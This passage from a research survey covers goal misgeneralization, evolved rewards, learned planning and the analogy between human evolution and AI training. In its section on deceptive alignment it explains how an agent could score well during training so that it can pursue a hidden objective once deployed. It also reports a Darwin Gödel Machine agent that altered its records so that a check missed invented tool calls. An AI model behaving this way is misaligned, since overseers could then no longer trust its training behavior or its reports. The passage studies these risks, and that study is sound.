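The speed and jumping pairs survive, but the leaping pair does not, because the policy trained for speed covers more distance in leaps than the policy trained for leaping. Something similar happened on the card table, where a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* did well on several other rewards and displaced the policies trained for them. The population narrowed to fewer behaviors, and in later generations the planner and mutator produced new kinds of rewards.

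With a single fitness function, one can ask whether an agent's reward agrees with it. Here, the survival rule applies to pairs of rewards and policies and does not specify how a policy should behave. One can still measure whether a policy does well by its own reward (the diagonal of the table). But to survive, a policy only has to beat random actions and the other policies in the population, so a poor policy can survive if the others are worse. One also cannot infer from a high score which reward trained a policy, since the speed policy also succeeds at leaping.

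The rule also doesn't test whether a reward is worth pursuing. A reward for lying still in an odd position would survive if the policy trained on it learned to do this better than the other policies did. Any preference for sensible goals has to come from the language model. One of the planner's directives was "Smooth Retro Runner: High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop," and the resulting policy learned a stable backward run. In such a case, one can compare the behavior with the directive, which stands in for an intended objective.

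Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with a version that had no planner. Averaged over the four environments, the final policies scored similarly on their own rewards (0.85 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1). Measured behavioral diversity was 1.8 times as high with the planner. However, each method's diversity was measured with its own rewards, so the two diversity values are not fully comparable. The comparison also used only three runs per environment.

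Bolouri and colleagues compared the runs on ten card tasks chosen before the search. They took 15 final policies from each run and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 training episodes, the controller won 62 percent of comparisons with policies trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. A controller using policies from the search without a planner won 53 percent. Rewards that nobody chose for a purpose can therefore produce useful skills, although the comparison doesn't count the computation used in the search that produced them.

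### Deriving the reward from fitness

The opposite approach is to work out what fitness is and reward agents for it directly. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue for this in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* because evolving a reward takes a lot of computation, since each candidate needs a lifetime of learning, and because the reward has no fixed target to evolve toward when many agents evolve together.

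From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. Abrantes and colleagues write the environment of agent i as

Eⁱ = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, π⁻ⁱ),

the probability of each next state given the present state, the agent's action and the policies π⁻ⁱ of everyone else. If the others never change, there is an optimal reward in the sense that Singh and colleagues defined. If the others also learn, Eⁱ changes, the same behavior leads to different numbers of offspring, and the optimal reward changes too. Suppose agents get an internal reward for attacking whomever they meet. That pays while everyone they meet is a competitor, but once their own family has grown, many of the victims are relatives. By the time evolution has adjusted the reward, the others' behavior may have changed again.

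Abrantes and colleagues avoid this by rewarding an agent for the number of copies of its genes in the population. The kinship k between two agents is the fraction of their genes that match, and at each step of its life agent i receives

rⁱ = Σⱼ k(gⁱ, gʲ),

summed over all living agents, including itself. An agent with one identical twin and two relatives that share half its genes gets 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 points per step. When it dies, it receives a final payment for the copies that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less. If each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and these three relatives live on indefinitely, the payment is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points. In practice, the program estimates it from the relatives' own predictions of their future reward.

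In the first test, five families lived on a grid where agents could collect food, attack neighbors and have offspring identical to themselves. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone. Then they became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and violence within families rose as relatives met more often. Later they learned to recognize relatives and mostly stopped attacking them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Average lifespan fell and the population grew. The reward formula stayed the same, but the behavior it favored changed as the other agents changed.

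Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, using family size as the CMA-ES score. Agents trained with their method reached larger populations and lived longer. When the two best families from each method shared one world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. Those families swept across the grid in a line, which gathers food efficiently when no other family is present. The derived reward can therefore train capable agents, though CMA-ES was not designed for opponents that change. CMA-ES also evolves behavior directly, not a reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a derived reward is better than an evolved one.

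The method also depends on information that real animals lack. The program has access to every agent's genes and counts the copies, and Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is possible only in a simulation. They say the reward is always aligned with fitness but is not necessarily the best one to learn from, as the work on optimal rewards would suggest.

The claim of alignment needs a qualification, because maximizing the expected number of copies can lead to extinction. Suppose one strategy triples a family in each generation with a probability of one half and otherwise wipes it out, while another always increases it by 20 percent. The first has the higher expected number of copies, since it multiplies that number by 1.5 per generation, but the chance that the family survives ten generations is less than one in a thousand. An agent that maximizes expected copies would choose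 the first strategy, and almost every family that did so would disappear. For future work, Abrantes and colleagues propose to address this by rewarding the logarithm of the growth in copies from one step to the next, which is close to the measure of long-run growth that Lo and Zhao use.

Rosseau and colleagues apply the same idea to a simpler case, the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger amount b, so a selfish player never cooperates. Each agent has a list of genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they share. Cooperating then changes an agent's reward by hb − c, so it raises the reward whenever c/b < h. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping a relative can spread if the relative's benefit times the relatedness exceeds what the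 helper loses.

In the main experiment, 64 agents had six genes each, with two variants per gene, and learned a separate response to every opponent. They cooperated with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above the threshold that the rule predicts, while agents rewarded only for their own payoff always defected. In a two-gene example where c/b is 0.4, an agent with genes 00 will cooperate with both 01 and 10 because it matches each of them on one gene, but 01 and 10 match on neither gene and will defect against each other. This pattern cannot occur when agents belong to fixed teams.

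This experiment confirms that the learners maximize the reward they receive, and the rule follows from the formula for that reward. It doesn't test whether the reward matches evolutionary fitness, because no agent is born or dies, and Rosseau and colleagues leave evolving populations to future work. The two may not match. With two variants per gene, strangers share half their genes on average, so the formula rewards an agent for helping an average stranger whenever b is more than twice c. In biology, relatedness measures how much more two individuals share than average members of the population do, so it is zero for such strangers. Helping them leaves the helper worse off and does not raise its genes' share of the population, so selection would work against it in a population of limited size.

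## When does a selected agent pursue the wrong goal in new conditions?

The lamp was always above the charger, so no trial could distinguish robots that sought the charger from robots that sought the lamp. Such trials leave the agent's goal underdetermined, meaning several goals fit the results equally well.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns points by reaching a coin. Suppose the coin lies at the right end in 98 percent of levels and somewhere else in the other 2 percent. The goals "reach the coin" and "go right" then differ in only 2 percent of levels. The probability that 50 random levels include none of these is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If the program reuses such a set in every generation, further evolution can't distinguish the two goals. If it draws 50 new levels each time, ten generations cover 500 levels, and the chance that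 none of them distinguishes the goals falls to 0.004 percent.

More trials of the same kind don't always help. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the score depends only on the light. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the points arrive shows that the points come from the lamp, but the search compares agents only by what they do, so it can't use the delay to choose between these two agents.

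### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents pursue when such goals require different behavior. They trained the agents by gradient descent rather than evolution, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The agents typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and did not see the test conditions beforehand.

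| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| First maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Second maze | Goal is a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time |
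| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agents stayed competent, still avoiding enemies and obstacles in CoinRun and finding their way through the mazes. In the last game, agents earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting keys had been a good strategy when keys were scarce, but half the keys in the test were useless. Some agents even tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were carrying.

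The second maze is different because nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is wrong only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

Langosco and colleagues then varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. When it was random in 2 percent of levels, the agents ignored the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. This is encouraging, but 2 percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, whereas a 50-level evaluation would contain only one such level on average. Variation helped less in the first maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

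Experimenters can also be too confident that a simple description such as "go right" captures an agent's goal. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they did not ignore it completely. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and in these agents the two learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made that wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic rated the position just before the wall highest.

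### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that misses the coin may have a wrong goal, or it may just be lost. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by asking which of two explanations better predicts the agent's path τ. The first treats it as an agent with some reward R, and the second as a device d that follows fixed rules:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards,

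p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices.

Here η is the probability given to each reward or device before anyone sees the path. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from an agent, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random and followed the old route only if they happened to cross it. However, the researchers generated these paths by simple rules, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments. In CoinRun, they had to judge from the agents' behavior.

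### Other systems and attempted remedies

The failure also occurs outside these games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from several kinds of learning system. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner, and it still did so when the experimenters substituted one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. In another, a language model saw worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before calculating a sum. When it later got a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question first.

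Examples of goal misgeneralization aren't easy to produce on demand. In a comment on the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers says they tried many ideas that weren't good enough to publish. They had expected a language model that summarizes news to make up facts when given essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. The published cases are evidence that the failure occurs, but not of how common it is.

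One response is to let the agent keep learning after conditions change. The method in *CoinRun* (2023) starts with the same kind of training, with the coin always at the right, then continues training on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward. The paper reports that the agent generalized to the correct goal. The method needs levels like those the agent will meet in use, which a designer may not have.

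Another response is to change how training weighs different levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximizing the average score with minimizing the worst regret. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's expected score. Suppose one agent always goes right and succeeds in 98 percent of levels, while another seeks the coin but fails by accident 5 percent of the time in every level. The first has the higher average, 98 percent to 95. But its regret is 1 wherever the coin is not in its path, while the second agent's regret is 0.05 everywhere. Minimizing the worst regret therefore selects the coin-seeker.

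The paper proves that an agent can misgeneralize its goal when training only approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In experiments on generated grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced this failure. Methods that used regret to choose the training levels were more robust, although they did not always minimize the worst expected regret. An evolutionary search could also score each candidate by its performance on its worst level, but this would not help in the 36 percent of evaluations that contain no separating level, so the search would also need a way to find such levels.

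None of these experiments tested evolved controllers. Floreano and Mondada did switch off the light tower that an evolved robot used as a cue, and the robot then drove in circles. This shows that the robot depended on the light, but only moving the light away from the charger would show which of the two it approached. The argument about equal scores also applies to evolution, but the failure rates from the experiments on controllers that weren't evolved may not.

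### When selection favors planning

An agent can go right by reflex, and Langosco and colleagues stress that they did not show a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for options that score well by its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model predicts that internal search becomes more useful as situations become more varied. They also discuss several other conditions:

- Pressure to compress can favor search even when the task never varies. A training method that penalizes length might produce a general maze solver from a single long maze, because a list of every turn would take more space.
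- A limit on computing time favors stored reflexes, because searching takes time during use.
- If the designer builds a planner into the agent, the agent gains less from developing another.
- Tasks that require predicting people may favor search, because people plan, and an agent that can model planning could use the same machinery for its own decisions.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that internal search would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found good evidence of learned planning in a fairly small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million weights and a memory that carries over from move to move, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. It has no built-in planner and was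 trained on 900,000 levels by gradient-based reinforcement learning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the network forms plans and that these plans influence its moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead the plans reach. A linear model used the network's internal activity to predict the boxes' movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different push, the network changed its action to match in 49 percent of cases on average. The rate was 82.5 percent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

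The network also used extra time to plan. When the researchers showed it the starting position six extra times before letting it move, it solved 4.7 percent more levels. Without the extra time, it sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60 percent faster while it circled than at other times.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets, then extends the paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

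The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of activity covering the board. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier moves lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 channels chosen at random from the 59. Making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

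Whether this network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly the term is defined. The 2024 study found no sign that it compares several complete plans by estimated value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in that sense. The competition between paths that the 2025 study found is closer to search, but the strength of a path's activity is not clearly an objective. The network represents where the targets are, and these experiments show how it plans to reach them. They don't show what it would pursue if the targets' usual appearance no longer identified them.

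Evolution could perhaps produce this kind of planning through a series of small improvements. A network that extends paths by a single square can already avoid some bad pushes, and each further square may help a little more, whereas half of a conventional route planner may be useless. However, a network of this size is a difficult target for random mutation.

An agent can predict the results of its actions and rate them with a learned reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that more accurate predictions make such an agent less likely to blunder, but if its ratings are biased, it will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

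### Scoring well in order to be selected

In the cases so far, a wrong goal survives because the trials happen not to expose it. Deceptive alignment is more troubling, because the agent scores well on purpose, in order to pursue a different objective later. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it:

1. The agent's objective covers what happens after the current round of training.
2. The agent has some model of the criterion that selects it.
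3. The agent expects the threat of being changed or discarded to end.

In one example, an agent crosses a small grid five times. It is trained during the first two runs and used in the last three. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If it goes to B in a training run, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and then to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows these rules and plans over all five runs will therefore go to A until training ends.

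Under evolution, the threat would usually be that the program discards the agent or gives it no offspring. Selection cannot distinguish this agent from one whose objective is to reach A, because both take the same path in training and get the same score. Shah and colleagues make the same point about an intended and a deceptive model that behave identically throughout training. Varied levels exposed the agents that went right, but they would not expose this one as long as it recognized the levels as training.

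Hubinger and colleagues think such an agent could be more likely than one that has adopted the training criterion as its own objective, partly because many more objectives happen to fit the training data than match the criterion everywhere. This counting argument is weak by itself, because the number of possible objectives does not determine how often a search reaches each one, and evolution tends to find behaviors that are easy to produce. The argument also assumes that the agent already meets all three conditions.

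The first condition, that an agent's objective extends beyond a single trial, is hard to explain by selection. If every trial is separate and the score counts only what happens within it, an agent gains nothing from such an objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear when these objectives would arise, and consider them most plausible where the task requires planning across trials.

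A deceptive agent also must spend some of its computation looking for the right moment to change its behavior. If computing time is limited, an agent that simply pursues the training criterion may do better. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the extra computation could be small on a difficult task, and that a deceptive agent may have a shorter description because it can learn the criterion from its surroundings instead of storing it.

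Finally, the agent has to distinguish training from use. If it can't tell which of the five runs it is in, its best strategy is to go to B at random, somewhat more than half the time. It then has about an 80% chance of going to B at least once during the two training runs, and selection can act on that. An agent that recognizes some feature of real use, such as a longer running time, can avoid this risk.

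Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and present no trained system that is deceptively aligned. Agents built around language models may meet the second condition much more easily than small evolved networks, since the model can read about its own evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 changed its records so that a check would miss invented tool calls. This is evidence that a search over such agents can produce changes that defeat a specific check, but not that the agent had an objective extending beyond the test.

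### Would evolution and gradient descent differ?

Both methods probably favor simple goals. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns to their training data even when training doesn't explicitly penalize complexity. Much of this tendency comes from the network's architecture, so an evolved network with the same architecture would probably share it. Random mutation also finds a behavior sooner if many genotypes produce it, which probably favors moving right over recognizing a coin, because moving right needs far less machinery. Methods such as NEAT, which start with minimal networks and add parts gradually, may strengthen this preference.

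Evolution may learn less than reinforcement learning does from the few levels that distinguish two goals. In reinforcement learning, when an agent happens to touch a misplaced coin, the reward makes the actions just before it more likely. An ordinary evolutionary search adds the result to a total score and uses that total to choose parents. Suppose coin-seekers and right-runners both die in 10 percent of levels, and the coin is misplaced in 2 percent. Coin-seekers then succeed in 90 percent of levels on average and right-runners in 88.2 percent. If each agent plays its own 50 random levels, a right-runner outscores a coin-seeker about a third of the time.

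A small advantage can still accumulate. If the number of offspring is proportional to average score, the coin-seekers multiply about 2 percent faster per generation and would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 230 generations. In a small population, chance may well eliminate them first. Testing all candidates on the same levels removes some of this noise, and drawing new levels each generation keeps the search from relying on one uninformative set.

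Deceptive alignment would also work differently under evolutionary search. With gradient descent, Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive agent's objective to become nearly fixed, because training puts little pressure on the objective once the agent makes no errors. In an evolutionary search, a high-scoring agent has more offspring, but random mutation can still change the offspring's objectives. Offspring that no longer have a reason to score well will usually die out, but those with a different hidden objective may score as well as their parent. The agent's line can therefore survive without its original objective, unless the search also keeps unchanged copies of the agent.

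One practical advantage of a population is that it may contain agents with the same score but different goals. A designer can run them all on new levels and look for places where their behavior differs, without knowing in advance which feature of the trials misled them. This works only if the population contains different goals. A search that selects strongly may leave only close relatives, and restarting with a new random seed may not help either. Langosco and colleagues' agents made the same kind of mistake in every training run, regardless of the seed.

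## What does human evolution show about agents produced by selection?

People are the most familiar agents that selection has produced, and they now live in conditions very different from those in which their ancestors evolved. Because natural selection has no designer, and therefore no intended objective, human evolution can be evidence only about the difference between a selection criterion and what the resulting agents pursue.

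To a first approximation, natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is the number of copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring or through relatives it helps. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. Plants respond in ways that selection has already tuned, but people also plan, so they can do things none of their ancestors did, such as build computers. They rarely plan to increase the number of copies of their genes. They want food, status and sex. Pursuing these led to descendants under ancestral conditions, but a couple that uses contraception can have sex without producing descendants.

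The argument is strongest for people who understand evolution. A biologist can work out how to have more descendants and still decide to have none, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap between what people want and what selection favored. Intelligence hasn't closed that gap, and it has given people more ways to satisfy their desires without reproducing.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the comparison to warn about AI in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For." One example is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for energy-rich food while providing almost no energy. Someone who knew only the selection criterion would not have predicted that people would invent it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) adds that engineers understand how a model's weights relate to its behavior even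 less well than anyone understands how a person's DNA relates to that person's behavior.

The pessimism in Yudkowsky and Soares's book also depends on their argument that some of the complications in what an AI ends up wanting will stay hidden until late and will be hard to fix. They accept that the situation would be different if every complication appeared early and were easy to fix.

In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution gave people any motive besides fitness. Working out how an action affects one's descendants takes abstract reasoning, and people have had a theory of natural selection for less than two centuries. A liking for sweet food works even in an infant, who has no theory. This explanation agrees with the work on optimal rewards, in which limited agents often do better with a reward that differs from fitness. It also limits what human evolution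 shows about other agents, because selection could hardly favor a desire for something that no ancestral brain could represent. An agent that can represent its selection criterion from the start might turn out differently.

### What natural selection favors

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human evolution is a success story. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. If intelligence tended to disconnect behavior from reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had stopped having children, but nobody has found any. He adds that some people consciously try to have many descendants, and that their genes would spread if other people's drives no longer led them to have children.

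The missing ruins are weak evidence, since as far as anyone knows only one species has reached a stage where it could fail this way. The population figure is harder to dismiss, but critics commenting on Cannell's post reply that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, rather than large populations, even if the species shrinks as a result.

Suppose a population is stable, and a new gene gives its carriers 10 percent more offspring than their neighbors. The gene also lowers everyone's reproduction, by an amount that grows with the share of carriers and reaches 20 percent when everyone has the gene. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene goes from 1 percent of the population to half in about 48 generations and keeps spreading. Once everyone has it, each generation is 12 percent smaller than the one before, because 1.1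 × 0.8 = 0.88.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, and that organisms have evolved defenses against genes that spread at their expense. His critics answer that most selection is among genes within a species. They concede that total numbers are a better guide while a species still has room to grow. By the relative measure, people in rich countries do poorly compared with what they could do. Someone who cared only about copies of their genes would use that wealth to raise as many children as possible.

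Under a broader reading of natural selection, anything that lasts is a success, including ideas and tools. Humanity may be doing very well by that standard, since it might one day spread to other stars. Many people hope it will, but their hope is poor evidence that they have adopted the criterion that selected them as their own goal, because continuing to exist helps with almost any aim.

Another view is that natural selection has no single objective, but favors particular traits at particular times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favors them. For example, when soot blackened English trees, birds found light-colored peppered moths more easily, and dark ones spread. When the air became cleaner, light moths spread again. Human ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, and most people still care for theirs. Contraception also departs less from past behavior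 than it seems to. Cannell notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and some foraging societies have limited their families by infanticide.

Defenders of the argument can accept nearly all of this, because they also claim that people have kept their ancestral desires while the effect of those desires on reproduction has changed. A shift in the favored traits also doesn't show that the selection criterion has shifted. As a population of Go-playing programs improves, an opening that used to win may start to lose, even though the search still selects for winning.

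Hamidi and Deacon argue that survival and replication don't provide a complete ranking of outcomes. Grass and grasshoppers both persist in their own niches, and nothing in evolution determines which is better. If they are right, we can't say exactly how far people have departed from evolution's objective, but we can still observe that people don't aim to spread their genes.

Cannell writes about how well humans score on fitness, and Hubinger and colleagues write about what humans pursue, so both can be right. The charger robot that steers toward the lamp gets a perfect score until someone moves the lamp, and the human population could grow for centuries without people valuing its growth. Cannell thinks only the score matters, which would be true if conditions never changed again. But a designer who wants to predict an agent's behavior in new conditions also needs to know what it pursues.

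### Selecting a genome and training a mind

A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, traces the phrase to a 2022 essay by Soares. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human history gives no reason to expect such a jump, because evolution and AI training work differently.

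Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome sets up a brain that learns for itself. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Human culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. In his view, human abilities grew suddenly because culture removed this bottleneck on passing on learning. Gradient descent adjusts the model directly and keeps what it learns, so AI training has no comparable bottleneck.

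In a separate argument about goals, Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as different training runs of the same system, because a modern human never lived in the ancestral environment and starts learning at birth, in modern conditions. This contradicts the common description of modern humans as agents that trained in the ancestral environment and now operate in a new one.

Suppose evolution gives the charger robot an internal reward for brightness, and the robot learns to drive to the lamp over the charger. If the designer then moves the lamp, the trained robot may follow it, which is goal misgeneralization. A newborn robot with the same reward that learns from scratch in the changed room also drives to the lamp, but it has learned what its reward reinforces. The fault is in the reward, which matched fitness only in the old room. Pope thinks modern people resemble the newborn robot, and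 that their behavior is therefore little evidence of how a trained AI will act when its surroundings change.

This is a good correction to the usual description, but people don't fit either case perfectly. Many of the women who took the first contraceptive pills in the 1960s had grown up before the pill existed, so they acted on desires that had formed under different conditions. Although people never stop learning, as Pope can reply, adults do not start again from nothing when a new technology appears.

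An agent also does not necessarily come to want its reward. The reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing just before, and the agent may never represent the reward itself. Many people would refuse a drug that kept their reward circuits active all day, because they care about their families or their work. Selection could therefore have worked properly without making people want fitness, or even the rewards that evolution gave them, which weakens the idea that human desires are a surprising failure.

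Human ancestors already wanted food and sex rather than copies of their genes, so the difference between human objectives and genetic fitness came from the selection process. The changed environment made that difference matter for behavior. More varied ancestral conditions might have produced drives that tracked fitness more reliably, but not necessarily a desire for fitness itself.

### How much one species can show

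Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. One case is enough to show that selection can produce planners that don't value the criterion used to select them, but not how often this happens. Humans count as one case, despite numbering eight billion, because they share nearly all of their evolutionary history.

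Other species provide more evidence about simple behavior. Newly hatched sea turtles find the ocean by crawling toward the brightest part of the horizon, so artificial lights can lead them inland. Such cases show that a selected behavior can stop improving fitness when conditions change. They are little evidence about agents that can also understand the selection criterion and make long-term plans.

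Pope thinks that if we understand why something happened in human evolution, and AI development lacks the same mechanism, we should stop citing evolution even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar past cases. Pope is right that a known mechanism is better evidence than a resemblance. But separate levels of selection and learning can't be the only cause of wrong goals, because the CoinRun agents trained directly by gradient descent also learned a substitute for the intended goal.

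In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist expects AI to repeat the pattern of human evolution, with inner goals that bear no resemblance to its training objective. The optimist answers that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time, and the training works. Both can cite real results from machine learning, which are better evidence about gradient descent than the history of one species is.

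Human evolution supports the claim that a selected tendency can continue after it stops serving the criterion that favored it. The stronger claim, that capable agents will by default depart from their criterion far enough to cause a catastrophe, needs other evidence, because most people still want or have children and have kept many of the tendencies that selection favored.

### Where the comparison fits artificial evolution

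In most artificial evolution, the dispute about what selection favors doesn't arise, because someone has written down the fitness function. The comparison with humans is closest when evolution sets an internal reward and each agent learns its behavior from that reward. This kind of search resembles a process that Pope thinks no sensible AI developer would copy. To copy it, he says, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective doesn't include what the developer values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process, and never intervene in its learning.

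Simulations of evolved rewards largely meet the first and third conditions. The imbalance is much smaller than in humans, since an average life in Kanagawa and Doya's baseline environment lasted only several thousand steps. Pope doubts that very large imbalances are ever efficient. He cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work that performed about as well with almost no inner-loop computation.

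The capture-the-flag agents also had a partial counterpart to human culture. They inherited trained networks as well as rewards, so learned skills accumulated across generations. Most other searches for rewards discard what each agent has learned, as evolution does in species without culture.

The comparison is weakest when evolution sets the behavior itself. Floreano and Mondada's robot had fixed connections and no internal reward, so it couldn't learn new ways to satisfy an inherited desire. If such a robot follows a misplaced lamp, it is more like a turtle hatchling crawling toward artificial light than a person using contraception. The comparison also fits agents built around language models poorly, because their tendencies come largely from the model's earlier training, and because the model that writes the mutations can use a description of the selection criterion, which no human ancestor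 could do.

Selective breeding is a closer parallel to artificial evolution in one respect, because a person chooses the criterion and watches the results. A breeder who wants tame dogs can test them with strangers, notice a bad tendency and choose different parents. Designers of artificial agents can also run the same candidate in many environments and inspect its internals. These checks are good reasons to expect better results than natural selection achieved. But breeders test dogs in situations much like the ones they will live in. Nobody can easily test what a far more capable agent would do with real power over its operators, because a realistic trial would be dangerous and the agent might recognize a simulated one.

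## How can the objective of an evolved agent be found out?

An agent's score is weak evidence of its objective, so a designer needs other evidence. Anyone who can run the agent can test it in new conditions. Other methods require access to the network's weights, the code and the reward, the records of earlier generations, or the reasoning a language model writes before it acts.

### Changing one feature at a time

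A behavioral test starts with a list of goals that would each explain what the agent has done so far. The experimenter looks for a change to the environment that would make the agent act differently depending on which of these goals it has, and makes only that change. For the charger robot, this means moving the lamp but not the charger. If the experimenter also repainted the floor and the robot then drove into a wall, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

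In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) ran such a test on evolved foragers. Each agent lived for 150 steps on a walled grid. Poison was scattered across the whole grid, while food appeared only in a zone in the southwest corner. An agent's score was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, and it could tell the two apart only when it stood on them. Successful agents explored in straight lines until they reached the food zone, then switched to grazing, turning aside to examine the items next to them. This behavior fits either of two goals, grazing in the southwest corner or grazing wherever there is food.

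The researchers then moved the food zone to the middle of the north wall. Agents with a sensor for their own position still grazed in the southwest and scored close to zero. Agents without that sensor found the new zone and grazed there. In an arena with two zones, they grazed in one until food became scarce, then explored until they reached the other. Both kinds of agent had evolved under the same fitness function, but their different sensors had led to different goals.

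An experimenter can also vary the features of a single object. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer studied an agent that slides left and right under falling objects. It had evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds, and it averaged 97 percent on 10,000 random trials. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only in the diamond's corners, three of which the agent can see. Beer tested all eight combinations of these corners. A single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent move away, while the corner pointing at the agent made almost no difference. Tests with ellipses, wedges and flat lines confirmed that the agent responds mainly to width. It generally catches objects narrower than about 33 units and avoids wider ones.

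The one exception was that the agent also caught many objects about 40 units wide, although it avoided narrower objects of 36 or 37 units and the full diamond, which is 42 units wide. Evolution had scored the agent only on circles and full diamonds, so selection had never acted on its response to anything in between. An experimenter who tried only a few widths could easily have missed these catches.

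### Tests that agents evolve to pass

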